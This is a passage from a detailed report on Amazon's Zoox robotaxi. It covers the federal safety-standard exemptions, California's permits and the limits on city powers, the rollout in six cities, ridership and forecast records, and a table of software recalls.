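| No. 104, windshield wiping and washing | Wipers and washers that keep the driver's view clear | The car has no wipers, but it can try to clean its sensors |
| No. 108, lamps and reflectors | Lights, reflectors and certain controls for working them | The ADS operates the lights, which switch between white and red according to the direction of travel |
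| No. 111, rear visibility | Mirrors and a camera image that show the driver what is behind | Sensors at the four corners cover all directions |
| No. 135, light vehicle brakes | A brake pedal, and brakes that stop the car within set distances | Electronic units apply the brakes when the ADS commands them |
| No. 201, interior impact | Protection for people who strike the inside of the car, with rules for sun visors | The car has no sun visors because no driver needs to see past the glare |
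| No. 205, glazing | Safe windows, with limits on scratching and distortion that keep the driver's view clear | Nobody drives by looking through the glass |
| No. 208, occupant crash protection | Seat belts, airbags, crash performance and warning labels in set places | Zoox uses its own airbag label, as the car has no sun visor to carry the usual one |

Most of these requirements help a person see out of the vehicle or work a control. According to Motor1, the exemption from the crash protection standard covers only the placement of airbag warning labels, so Zoox must still meet the standard's requirements for belts, airbags and crash tests.

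The braking exemption is more significant because a car that cannot stop is dangerous whether a person or a computer is driving. NHTSA could waive the requirement for a brake pedal without accepting longer stopping distances.

### Equal overall safety, and the objection about data

The Safety Act gives four possible grounds for a Part 555 exemption. Zoox chose the one for cases where the standards would prevent a company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. This ground allows a vehicle to lack a required part if its design as a whole is as safe as a compliant car's. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the Act.

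Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, said that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", as Carrier Management (2026) reported. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately. The agency can compare the robotaxi's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but this does not show whether the software will detect a pedestrian in time to brake.

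Peter Kurdock, general counsel of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, said Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. He complained that "there really was no data behind the promises" the company had made (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*).

NHTSA's grant notice contains a passage relevant to this complaint. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes the agency as noting that no federal performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. NHTSA wrote that when deciding on an exemption, it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance".

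That is a fair answer to the charge that NHTSA misapplied the legal test. If the standards set no minimum for automated driving, a compliant robotaxi with a steering wheel would not have to pass a federal driving test either. But the group's wider concern remains, because the finding of equal overall safety does not establish that Zoox's software drives as well as a person, and passengers could easily think it does.

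NHTSA also had more information than the public. It had asked Zoox about the ADS and was entitled to monthly reports on the demonstration fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, has complained that most companies do not report their mileage with their crashes, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate. The demonstration exemption required Zoox to give NHTSA its mileage, so the agency could calculate Zoox's rate even when outsiders could not. Kurdock may be right that the public application contained little data, but that would not mean NHTSA decided without any.

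### The cap and the conditions

The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period until 31 July 2028, for a maximum of 5,000. Funk and O'Neil reported a limit of 2,500 over the two years, which is half the actual number. The cap will not restrict Zoox soon, because the company had only 105 driverless cars in July 2026.

Zoox had built those 105 cars before the exemption took effect, which created a legal problem. NHTSA addressed it with an interim final rule, which takes effect without the usual prior public comment. The rule gave the administrator discretion to apply an exemption to vehicles already built, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Zoox could then use its existing fleet to start charging fares in Las Vegas in August.

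NHTSA said in *Zoox* (2026), its request for public comment, that it might set conditions lasting for the vehicles' useful lives. This suggests that cars built under the exemption could continue to operate after its end date in July 2028, even if Zoox could not build more.

The main condition is the Operational Authorization, a document in which NHTSA sets limits on how Zoox may operate. The agency can issue new ones as the ADS matures. The 2025 letter contained both the exemption and the operating limits, and it lasted a year. Under Part 555, the exemption can stay the same for two years while NHTSA widens or tightens the operating limits, so Zoox can expand without applying for a new exemption each time. The drawback is that the public, which had 30 days to comment on the application, may have no comparable chance when the service reaches a new city.

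Carrier Management reported several other conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes, inappropriate stops on roads and similar events.
- All remote operators must be in the United States.
- Zoox must publish maps.
- It may not sell the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA can adjust the conditions, including where the car may operate, according to how the vehicles behave. Morrison said it could also "pull the exemption" if it saw major safety problems. These powers are the agency's main response to the gap in federal standards, which include no driving test for the ADS.

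### The missing authorization for Los Angeles

No Operational Authorization for Los Angeles or any other city had become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear which roads, speeds, weather and fleet size NHTSA has approved for Santa Monica. This is surprising because the agency had said in March that any letters changing the operating terms would be public.

The Part 555 exemption is the likeliest legal basis for the rides in Santa Monica. Motor1 described it as applying to Las Vegas, but NHTSA granted it for the vehicle. If Zoox is relying on this exemption, it should have an Operational Authorization that covers the area. Zoox could instead have a newer demonstration exemption, which would suit a service that charges no fares and carries only employees, their families and their friends. The demonstration exemption of August 2025 does not cover the rides, because it did not list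 Los Angeles and expired three months before the launch.

Zoox probably did not launch without federal permission, since that would put its paid service in Las Vegas at risk. But the public cannot compare how the cars operate in Santa Monica with the limits NHTSA set. San Francisco's 25 mph ceiling cannot be used to infer any Santa Monica limit, because NHTSA set a different ceiling for each of the three places in the 2025 letter.

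### Rules that could replace the exemption

NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves. By the end of July 2026 it had proposed updates to the rules on gear shifting, windscreen defrosting and wiping, tyre labels and brakes. The brake proposal, made in June, would let robotaxis operate without a brake pedal. The agency had also announced plans to revise the standards for controls and displays, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. It said individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once this work was complete.

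NHTSA had formally proposed changes to three of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption and had four others on its list of planned changes. The glazing standard was in neither group, so Zoox might still need an exemption for its windows unless NHTSA also changes that standard.

Tesla is relying on these changes for its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla has not applied for an exemption, and Axios considers it unlikely to do so now. Rob Grant, who previously worked at Cruise and the driverless trucking company Aurora, told Axios that NHTSA's statement about its limited authority would make it easier for Tesla to certify the car itself. Zoox tried to do the same in 2022, but Tesla would be certifying under rules that no longer required those controls.

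A company that certifies a robotaxi in this way would not need an Operational Authorization, because NHTSA attaches that condition to an exemption. The agency could still investigate the car and order recalls, but it would lose its power to set operating limits in advance. National standards for automated driving could partly replace that power. NHTSA is funding a $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering body SAE International, to gather data and develop the first such standards. The three-year project is due to finish about a year after Zoox's exemption expires.

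## California's permits and what Zoox may do under them

The federal exemption lets Zoox deploy a car without driver controls, but the company still needs state permits from the DMV to operate the car and from the CPUC to carry passengers. By November 2026, Zoox held the types of permit it needed for free rides but apparently still lacked the CPUC's permission to charge for them.

### The DMV's three permits

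A 2012 law required the California DMV to write rules for the testing and public use of driverless cars. Rules for testing with a safety driver took effect in September 2014, and rules for driverless testing and deployment followed in April 2018, according to a DMV news release. Testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and deployment each have their own permit, and a company can hold all three at once.

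A permit to test with a safety driver is valid on any public road in the state, so Zoox did not need separate DMV approval for Los Angeles when its Highlanders arrived there in 2025. California DMV (2026) listed 26 holders of this permit in October, including Tesla, which had neither of the other two permits.

Only six companies could test without a driver. The DMV approves where, when, how fast and in what weather each of them may test. WeRide, for instance, may test in San Jose and Santa Clara during the day at up to 50 mph. Zoox received its first driverless testing permit in September 2020, for streets near its headquarters. ITS International reported that applicants then needed $5 million in insurance or a bond. They also had to confirm that they had tested their cars in controlled conditions resembling the planned area. The DMV now also expects a safety case and a minimum test mileage.

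A deployment permit lets a company offer its technology commercially, outside a testing programme, as California DMV (2021) explained when it issued permits to Waymo and Cruise. Four companies held one in November 2026, but not all of them run taxis. Mercedes-Benz's permit covers a system that drives on freeways during the day at up to 40 mph.

Both driverless permits apply only in approved places. In March 2025, Zoox's driverless testing permit covered Foster City and part of San Francisco, according to California DMV (2025). Waymo's approvals have grown to cover more than 100 cities, and the California DMV's list of them includes Santa Monica. Zoox cannot use Waymo's approval, because the DMV assesses each company's vehicle and software separately.

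### The CPUC's four permits

California law classifies a robotaxi company as a charter-party carrier, the same category as a limousine firm. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) created two pilot permits for self-driving car companies in 2018 and two deployment permits in 2020. In each pair, one permit covers cars with a safety driver and the other covers cars without one. Only the driverless permits are useful for Zoox's robotaxi.

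A company applying for either the driverless pilot permit, for free rides, or the driverless deployment permit, for paid rides, must submit a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan describes how the company will protect riders when there is no driver to help them.

To get a driverless deployment permit, a company files an advice letter, a formal request that cities and other interested parties can protest. CPUC staff review it and draft a resolution, and the commissioners then vote. According to the application log in CPUC (2026), Cruise waited about seven months for its first approval and Waymo about eight.

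Staff approved Waymo's later requests for larger service areas in about six weeks in 2024 and eight weeks in 2025. A January 2026 request covered further expansion and the new Ojai vehicle, and staff did not approve it until 14 August, in a letter by Huneycutt (2026). The new vehicle may have added to the work, but the request also drew protests, so the delay cannot be attributed to the vehicle alone.

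### What Zoox held in November 2026

The DMV's list shows that Zoox had all three DMV permits by 5 November. Quartz (2026) reported on 30 July that Zoox still needed a deployment permit, so the DMV must have granted it in the following 14 weeks.

The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists only pilot permits for Zoox. This is consistent with Zoox's quarterly filings, from which Platform Aeronaut counted 50,433 driverless trips under the pilot from April to June 2026. Zoox could have obtained a deployment permit after that, but on 25 November Hall was still describing the San Francisco service as an early rider programme and mentioned paid rides only in Las Vegas.

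Zoox had not applied for a driverless deployment permit by 25 February 2026, when the CPUC's log listed applications only from Cruise and Waymo. In July, Zoox said it was working with California regulators to meet the requirements for paid rides, Smart Cities Dive reported. It is unclear whether Zoox has applied since. If it filed in early December and waited as long as Cruise or Waymo did, the commissioners would vote in July or August 2027. That would be late for Zoox's plan to offer rides through Uber's app by mid-2027, if it intends to charge for them.

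Zoox's pilot permit applies to public highways throughout California and does not specify a city. It is valid only alongside a DMV testing permit, so the DMV sets the geographical limit. Zoox's approved locations appear separately from the DMV's main list, so that list alone does not confirm that Santa Monica is approved. The launch is good indirect evidence that it is, since driving there without approval would put Zoox's permits across the state at risk. But the launch does not show which speeds, hours or weather the DMV approved.

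### Zoox's file at the CPUC

In December 2018, Zoox became the first company allowed to carry members of the public in the CPUC's pilot with safety drivers, according to Transport Topics. It applied for the driverless pilot on 19 July 2023, five months after its robotaxi first drove in Foster City.

The application was subject to rules written for limousines and charter buses, including one that requires a commercial registration for vehicles carrying passengers for hire. Zoox's cars instead had manufacturer plates, which let a carmaker use its own vehicles on public roads without registering them in the ordinary way. Zoox asked for an exemption on 16 February 2024, arguing that the plates did not affect how the service operated (Zoox, 2024). The CPUC granted it five days later and amended Zoox's permit to include the driverless pilot (CPUC, 2024).

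Zoox had also told the agency that it would register its robotaxis commercially from the 2024 model year. But it asked for the same exemption again (Zoox, 2025), and the CPUC granted it on 20 February 2025. At least some of the cars evidently still had manufacturer plates.

The second problem was equipment. Charter-party carriers must put each vehicle through a 19-point inspection before it enters service, and then every 12 months or 50,000 miles, whichever comes first. The checklist includes windscreen wipers, mirrors, the front seat adjuster and the speedometer, none of which the robotaxi has. It also includes the exhaust system, which the robotaxi lacks because it is electric.

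CPUC staff told Zoox on 16 December 2024 that it needed an exemption from these rules to renew its driverless permit. Zoox (2024) requested the exemption two days later. It argued that an inspector can check only equipment that a vehicle has and is legally required to have, and that Zoox's own daily checks and continuous monitoring served the same purpose. The CPUC renewed the permit on 21 December.

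Zoox argued that California excuses driverless cars from having equipment meant for human drivers as long as they otherwise comply with federal rules. As evidence of compliance, Zoox stated that the robotaxi was certified to all applicable FMVSS, but it did not mention NHTSA's open investigation. CPUC staff may have known about the investigation from elsewhere, but nothing in the request would have prompted them to ask.

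When NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption in August 2025, Zoox could no longer rely on its statement about certification. It discussed the change with CPUC staff on 7 August and sent a new request a week later. In the new request, Zoox cited the federal exemption instead and kept most of its other arguments. This time its general counsel also attested to the facts under penalty of perjury.

The revised argument was sounder than the original, because a vehicle with a valid exemption can legally operate without the equipment the exemption covers. But Zoox's state permission now depends partly on a federal one. If NHTSA withdrew the exemption, Zoox would also lose its main reason for skipping parts of the state inspection.

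The CPUC limited both exemptions to 12 months, so by the dates in its *Class P Charter-Party Permit*, they would have ended in December 2025 and February 2026. Zoox was still reporting driverless passenger trips in the spring of 2026, so the agency presumably renewed them or accepted new requests.

The permit lasts until 21 December 2027. Its ban on compensation for test rides would presumably rule out payments from Uber as well as fares from passengers. Within ten days of putting a car into service, Zoox must add it to the vehicle list it files with the CPUC. Zoox may not run round-trip sightseeing tours.

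### Which permit each step needs

A company can carry employees without a CPUC driverless permit, as Zoox has done. Its Foster City office shuttle began under a DMV permit in February 2023, according to Freethink's *Zoox deploys first-of-their-kind robotaxis in California*. Zoox did not apply for the CPUC's driverless pilot until July 2023.

In 2018, Transport Topics wrote that companies with only a DMV testing permit could carry only employees and contractors. The safest reading is therefore that Zoox needs the CPUC's driverless pilot permit, which it already has, to carry employees' families and friends in Santa Monica.

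| Step | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Zoox's position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rides for employees | Driverless testing | None | Held the permit |
| Free rides for families, friends and invited members of the public | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | Held both |
| Paid rides | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Held the DMV permit and apparently not the CPUC permit |

The second row covers both the current rides and the Zoox Explorers programme planned for 2027, so Zoox should need no new type of state permit to start inviting people from a waitlist, provided its DMV approval covers the area. Zoox seems to have begun with employees, families and friends out of caution, or because it was short of cars, rather than because of a limit set by California.

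To charge fares, Zoox would need the CPUC permit it lacks. It would also have to register its cars commercially, because manufacturer plates are meant only for limited testing and demonstration.

### New state rules in 2025 and 2026

Before July 2026, California police who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket, because traffic citations go to drivers. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, an officer can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The notice is not a fine, but the DMV learns of the violation through it and can act if a pattern emerges.

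Before April 2026, the DMV's main sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, which would stop a whole service even if the problem was limited to one type of road. The new rules let the DMV impose narrower limits, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

The rules also change what companies report. The DMV's earlier annual figures focused on miles driven and how often a safety driver took control. Companies with testing permits logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Zoox's robotaxi has no driver's seat, so safety-driver takeovers cannot measure its performance. The new rules require companies to report system failures, hard braking and stuck vehicles, all of which apply to the robotaxi. The DMV also set training and permit requirements for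 remote drivers and assistants.

The CPUC is revising its own rules more slowly. On 28 August 2025, it opened a new proceeding to address questions that an earlier one left unresolved. The topics include partnerships between driverless-car companies and other regulated passenger carriers (CPUC, 2025), so the proceeding could affect Zoox's plans with Uber.

A year later, Baker (2026), one of the agency's commissioners, made the first major proposal in *Track 1A Decision*. Under it, a company would not need an exemption for equipment that state and federal law do not require its vehicle to have, so Zoox would no longer need its inspection exemption. Other exemptions would last as long as the company kept its permit and the facts stayed the same. Currently, staff can grant a pilot exemption for 12 months and renew it once, although pilots often last longer.

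Zoox, Waymo and Volkswagen had asked for longer exemptions. Zoox also opposed having to attest that its operations were equivalent to those the rules require, and said staff should judge the arguments in the request. Baker wrote that nobody had contested the exemptions and that the CPUC had seen no safety problems related to them. This record supports the change for wipers and speedometers. The case is weaker for the rule on attestations, because the 2024 request shows that a company's arguments can lack an important fact.

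The proposal has no legal effect unless the commissioners approve it, and they could vote as early as 8 October 2026. It also covers how companies disclose their operational design domain (the conditions in which their vehicles are designed to drive themselves), access to airports, and safety protocols for purpose-built vehicles. The CPUC will decide separately whether children may ride alone.

### What a city may regulate

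California regulates robotaxi operators as charter-party carriers, which the state licenses, rather than as taxis, which cities license. Zoox's permit maintains this distinction by banning taxi meters and roof lights. Santa Monica therefore cannot set Zoox's fares, limit the size of its fleet or require it to get a city taxi licence.

The state's Vehicle Code applies throughout California, but a city may add its own traffic rules where the code allows. For example, according to the CPUC permit, a city may forbid commercial vehicles to pick up or drop off passengers more than 18 inches from the kerb. A robotaxi that stopped in a traffic lane to let someone out would break such a rule.

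Local bodies have the most control over property. Zoox needs the operator's permission to enter an airport, so Los Angeles, which owns the region's main airport, can keep the cars away from its terminals. Santa Monica can set terms for using its car parks, and it has gone to court over noise and other disturbance from Waymo's charging lots.

Cities can also object while the state is considering a permit, but they cannot veto it. After the CPUC approved paid services by Waymo and Cruise in August 2023, three San Francisco agencies asked it to suspend the approvals and then to rehear the cases. San Francisco had complained that stalled cars were blocking fire engines and buses. Baker notes that Waymo's approval survived the legal challenge. The city's transport agency has continued to press its views in the new proceeding, most recently in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal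 Transportation Agency* (2026).

Cities argue that they should have more power because they deal with the consequences. Their firefighters have to get past a stalled car, their buses wait behind it, and their residents complain to the council about noise. City staff also know about a school's pickup times or a street market before a state agency does.

Companies want one set of rules for the whole state because cars cross city boundaries. Santa Monica covers about eight square miles and borders Los Angeles on every side except the ocean. If the two cities set different limits on weather or fleet size, a car could become illegal partway through a short ride. Each city would also need engineers who could evaluate an ADS, and a small city would struggle to hire them.

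The companies' argument is convincing for the vehicle and its software, which are the same on both sides of a city boundary, but much less so for kerbs, charging sites and temporary road closures, which differ from street to street. A city could control these without deciding whether the car drives safely, and California already allows cities some of this control. Cases where a car's behaviour causes a local problem, such as repeatedly stopping outside a fire station, are harder. A city can record the incidents and complain, but only the state can restrict the company's permit.

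## 2025 and 2026: from free rides in Las Vegas to five other cities

Zoox had put its robotaxi on the streets of five cities before it reached Santa Monica, not counting its office shuttle in Foster City. The time it took to move between stages in those cities is the best guide to when people in Santa Monica might be able to ride. In the table, employee rides include rides for employees' families and friends.

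| City | Test fleet | Employee rides | Invited riders | Open to anyone | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 2023 or earlier | 2023 | About August 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 10 August 2026 |
| San Francisco | 2017 | November 2024 at the earliest | 18 November 2025 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Austin | Mid-2024 | Spring 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Miami | Mid-2024 | Spring 2026 | Planned for 2026 | Not yet | Not yet |
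| Atlanta | Spring 2025 | November 2026 | Planned for 2027 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Santa Monica | Spring 2025 | November 2026 | Waitlist planned for 2027 | Not yet | Planned for 2027 |

### Las Vegas

Zoox tested the robotaxi in Las Vegas for two years before it let the public ride. It carried employees first and then their friends and families, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*. In the few weeks before the launch, it also invited guests to try the service and comment on it, as Mathews reported in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas* (2025).

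On 10 September 2025, Zoox opened the service to anyone with its app. At first the cars ran only between five fixed stops: the hotels Resorts World, Luxor and New York-New York, the entertainment complex AREA15, and the golf venue Topgolf. Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025) reported that staff at certain stops helped with pick-ups and drop-offs.

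The Nevada Transportation Authority's *Order and Permit* (2025), a temporary permit dated 18 June, allowed Zoox to carry passengers in Clark County "as free rides only" and in no more than 65 vehicles. The vehicle cap made little difference at first because Zoox had only about 50 cars in Las Vegas and San Francisco combined.

In March 2026 Zoox said it had more than doubled the number of stops, adding the convention centre and most of the large hotels on the Strip. In September it began trips between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, its first airport service, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026). The test fleet had been driving at the airport since spring 2025, so adding this one destination took almost as long as preparing for the first rides in Santa Monica. By mid-November the service also covered downtown and the Arts District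 and ran from 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., according to Focal News' *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026).

Zoox began charging fares on 10 August 2026, eleven months after the public launch. Each fare combines a base price with charges for distance and time, according to The Next Web's *Zoox will start charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas*. Zoox calculates the fare before the ride from the best available route, so a detour should not raise the price. KTNV's *Zoox to begin charging for robotaxi rides in Las Vegas* reported that the company may add fees at the airport and at two large venues, the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena.

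Zoox said it would price its rides to compete with the "comfort" tier of ride-hailing apps, which costs more than the basic service. TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* reported in September that Zoox's fares were slightly higher than standard Uber and Lyft fares. By 21 August, Nevada had also allowed Uber, Tesla and Waymo to charge for robotaxi rides, as Moon reported in *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service* (2026).

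### The partnership with Uber

Zoox and Uber announced in March 2026 that Uber's customers would be able to ride in Zoox's cars, first in Las Vegas and then in Los Angeles. It was Zoox's first agreement with an outside ride-hailing platform. The deal runs for several years, and the companies did not disclose how they would share the revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026).

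The Las Vegas service started on 16 November. Customers cannot order a Zoox directly, but the Uber app may match them with one when they request an ordinary service such as UberX or Comfort. They can improve their chances by switching on autonomous rides in the app's settings, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026) reports that there is no surcharge for a driverless car.

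Nevada has approved up to 1,000 robotaxis in Clark County under Uber's partnerships with Zoox and Motional, another driverless-car company. That is about ten times the size of Zoox's whole fleet in the summer. Zoox will maintain its own cars in Las Vegas, although Uber provides maintenance and other services for some of its driverless partners. Zoox and Uber also signed an agreement with the casino operator MGM Resorts to work on pick-up points and signs at its Las Vegas properties.

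Zoox plans to start commercial service in Los Angeles in 2027 and offer rides there through Uber by the middle of that year. It will also keep taking bookings through its own app. Uber could bring in many customers who have never heard of Zoox.

### San Francisco

Zoox has gone more slowly in San Francisco, even though its test fleet has driven there since 2017. It began testing its robotaxis there in November 2024, and for about a year only employees and their friends and families could hail one, as Korosec reported in *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco* (2025). Zoox opened a public waitlist on 10 September 2025 and invited the first people from it on 18 November.

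These Zoox Explorers could travel between any two suitable points in the service area, while the first passengers in Las Vegas had to use fixed stops. The Robot Report's *Zoox offers its first public autonomous rides in San Francisco* (2025) described the area as most of SoMa, the Mission and the Design District, neighbourhoods in the east of the city.

In March 2026, Zoox said it would quadruple its San Francisco service area starting that spring, to cover much of the city's eastern half, including Chinatown, North Beach and the Marina. Zoox argued that most ride-hailing happens in these districts, and that many competitors had started in quieter residential ones. In May, it opened a downtown lounge where people could look inside the car and take a demonstration ride. TechSpot dated an expansion to June, when Zoox added trips to eight restaurants and to landmarks such as the Ferry Building.

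San Francisco rides were still free in September. Zoox had applied for the DMV deployment permit by then, and Carly Wyatt, its vice president of communications and marketing, called the approval "a couple-month process". The company had the DMV permit by 5 November but apparently still lacked the CPUC permit to charge fares.

### Austin, Miami and Atlanta

The test fleet reached Austin and Miami in mid-2024, and the robotaxi followed in spring 2026. Zoox started in a small part of each city. The Austin area included downtown, Rainey Street, East Cesar Chavez and the bars of Sixth Street, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. Only employees, their families and their friends could ride.

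Zoox planned to admit Explorers in Austin and Miami later in 2026. It had apparently not done so by late November, when Hall listed San Francisco as the company's early rider programme and said only that the robotaxi had begun driving in the other two cities. Reuters' *Amazon's Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026) had reported in August that Zoox was carrying passengers in Austin and Miami for free as part of testing, but those passengers could have been employees and their guests.

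Atlanta is the closest match for Santa Monica. Zoox's test fleet arrived in both places in spring 2025, and its robotaxis followed in both in November 2026, within two weeks of each other. The first area in Atlanta is around Atlantic Station and Home Park, and Zoox plans to start the Explorers programme there in 2027, CBS News reported. In *Driverless Zoox Pods Start Carrying Passengers in Midtown Atlanta* (2026), Focal News expected a public waitlist in the coming months.

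### Miles, riders and cars

Zoox's robotaxis passed one million miles around the start of December 2025 (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*). The total was nearly two million on 24 March 2026 and more than three million in early August, so the robotaxis drove roughly 8,000 miles a day in both periods. These rounded totals show little growth in daily mileage up to August, although Zoox called 2026 its "year of growth".

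Ridership is harder to establish. CleanTechnica's *Zoox Hits Big Milestone* (2026), which reproduces Zoox's March announcement, reports more than 350,000 riders. It also says that over 500,000 people had joined the waitlist, a figure easily mistaken for a passenger count. By August, Axios was reporting nearly one million riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. The Next Web reported nearly one million rides rather than riders.

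Up to four people can share a ride, so there can be more riders than rides. If the average trip carried two people, a million riders would mean 500,000 rides.

"Riders" is the more plausible unit. Zoox used it in March. Between then and early August, the total rose by up to 650,000 while the cars drove a little over a million miles. If each rider had taken a separate trip, the cars would have averaged only about one and a half to two miles per trip, including the distance driven empty between customers. That is possible on the Strip but very short for a whole fleet.

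The increase is surprising even as a count of people. Up to March, Zoox had carried about one rider for every five or six miles driven. From March to August, it carried about one for every two miles or less. Fuller cars, busier routes, fewer test miles and a change in how Zoox counts could all have contributed, but the published totals do not show which did.

Zoox's fleet grew from about 50 cars in September 2025 to 105 in July 2026. TechSpot put it at about 100 in September 2026, compared with nearly 4,000 for Waymo. By August, Waymo was completing about 500,000 trips a week, so it carried as many passengers in a week or two as Zoox had in total.

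By November, Zoox had to divide its cars among six cities. In July, it had fewer robotaxis in total than the 150 parking spaces under discussion in Santa Monica. Zoox may have built many more since then, but if it has not, a shortage of cars could delay public rides even where it has every permit it needs.

### What riders report

Most of the published evidence of what passengers think comes from Zoox. In March 2026 it reported an average rating of 4.7 stars in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Every ride until then had been free, and many passengers had sought out the car for its novelty, so the rating may not predict the opinions of people who pay to ride to work. Zoox said it was only beginning to see people use the service as ordinary transport.

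In response to feedback, Zoox made its arrival estimates more precise, showed riders an estimate before they booked, and promised shorter waits and smoother driving. Passengers had presumably complained about these things, but Zoox did not publish an average wait time. It also added lights and sounds to help people find their own car in a crowded pick-up area.

Independent accounts of the rides are brief. TravelAwaits' *Inside New Zoox Robotaxi Ride Options in Las Vegas* described a usually short queue and a limited choice of routes along the Strip. Entrepreneur's *Amazon's New Robotaxi Looks Like a Toaster and Has No Steering Wheel* reported that Med Trimidal, a retired electrical engineer who rode in June 2026, found the trip exciting but the lack of a driver disconcerting at first.

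Entrepreneur also reported that NHTSA allows the paid service only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or lower. This would keep the cars off freeways, so longer trips could take more time than with a human driver. The limit would matter more in greater Los Angeles than on the Strip.

### How long Santa Monica might wait

Zoox took about 21 months to go from its first test cars to employee rides in Austin and Miami, and 18 to 20 months in Atlanta and Santa Monica. The time from employee rides to rides for invited members of the public has varied more, from no more than 12 months in San Francisco to about two years in Las Vegas. In Austin and Miami, Zoox had apparently not yet invited members of the public eight months after employee rides began.

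If Santa Monica follows San Francisco or Las Vegas, its first invited riders would board between late 2027 and late 2028. The earlier date fits Zoox's plan to open a waitlist in 2027. In San Francisco, people waited at least ten weeks between joining the list and riding, so if the Santa Monica waitlist opens late in 2027, public rides might not start until 2028.

Zoox began charging fares in Las Vegas 11 months after its public launch there, and its San Francisco rides were still free more than 12 months after the first invited riders. Adding 11 months to the dates above would put paid rides in Santa Monica in late 2028 at the earliest, well after the planned start in 2027.

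However, this comparison is loose because permits caused much of the earlier delay. Zoox could not charge for rides in Las Vegas until NHTSA granted it a federal exemption, and it began charging less than two weeks later. It does not have to wait for that exemption again, but in California it needs the CPUC's approval. The timing of that approval depends on when Zoox applies and how long the agency takes, not on how long the cars have been in Santa Monica. Fares could therefore come sooner than the Las Vegas timetable suggests, or later if the application draws protests.

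### Zoox's record on forecasts

Zoox has usually been late when it has predicted paid or public service.

| Forecast | Source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Paid service by the end of 2025 | Mathews | Began in Las Vegas on 10 August 2026 |
| No waitlist in San Francisco by the end of 2026 | Korosec | Still an early rider programme on 25 November 2026 |
| Paid rides in Las Vegas in early 2026 | Gerut | Began on 10 August 2026 |
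| Paid rides in the San Francisco Bay Area later in 2026 | Gerut | Apparently still without the CPUC permit in November 2026 |
| Rides through Uber in Las Vegas in summer 2026 | Zoox and Uber | Began on 16 November 2026 |
| Robotaxis in Austin and Miami soon after 24 March 2026 | CleanTechnica | In Austin by 31 March, and in Miami that spring |
| Explorers in Austin and Miami in 2026 | CleanTechnica | No sign of them by 25 November 2026 |

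In early December, some forecasts were still a few weeks from their deadlines, but Zoox looked very unlikely to offer paid rides in the Bay Area before the end of the year because the CPUC takes a long time to review a first application.

Levinson had made both of his December 2025 forecasts conditional on regulatory approval, so the company was not solely responsible for those delays. Zoox predicted its own operations more accurately, such as when it would put robotaxis on the road in Austin. The lack of Explorers in Austin and Miami is harder to blame on fare permits, because their rides would be free.

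The plan to offer rides through Uber in Los Angeles by mid-2027 depends on both Zoox and the regulators. Zoox joined Uber's app in Las Vegas 14 months after opening to the public there. In Los Angeles, it would have about seven months from the first employee rides to open to the public, join the app and, if it wants to charge for rides, get the CPUC's permission.

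## 2025 and 2026: recalls, crashes and Zoox's argument that it is safe

Zoox recalled its driving software five times between March 2025 and July 2026. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and fix it. Zoox owns all its cars, so it can fix these defects by installing new software. In four of the five cases, it had updated every affected car in use before filing the recall.

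| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Incident that revealed it | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | 258 | Needless hard braking | Two motorcycle crashes, April 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| 1 May 2025 | 270 | Wrong prediction of another car's path above 40 mph | Collision in Las Vegas, 8 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 |
| 22 May 2025 | 270 | Losing track of a person lying beside the car | Scooter crash in San Francisco, 8 May 2025 | 21 May 2025 |
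| 22 December 2025 | 332 | Needless crossing of lane lines near junctions | Wide right turn, 26 August 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| 8 July 2026 | 105 | Failure to detect heavy smoke | Fire scene in Las Vegas, 20 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 |

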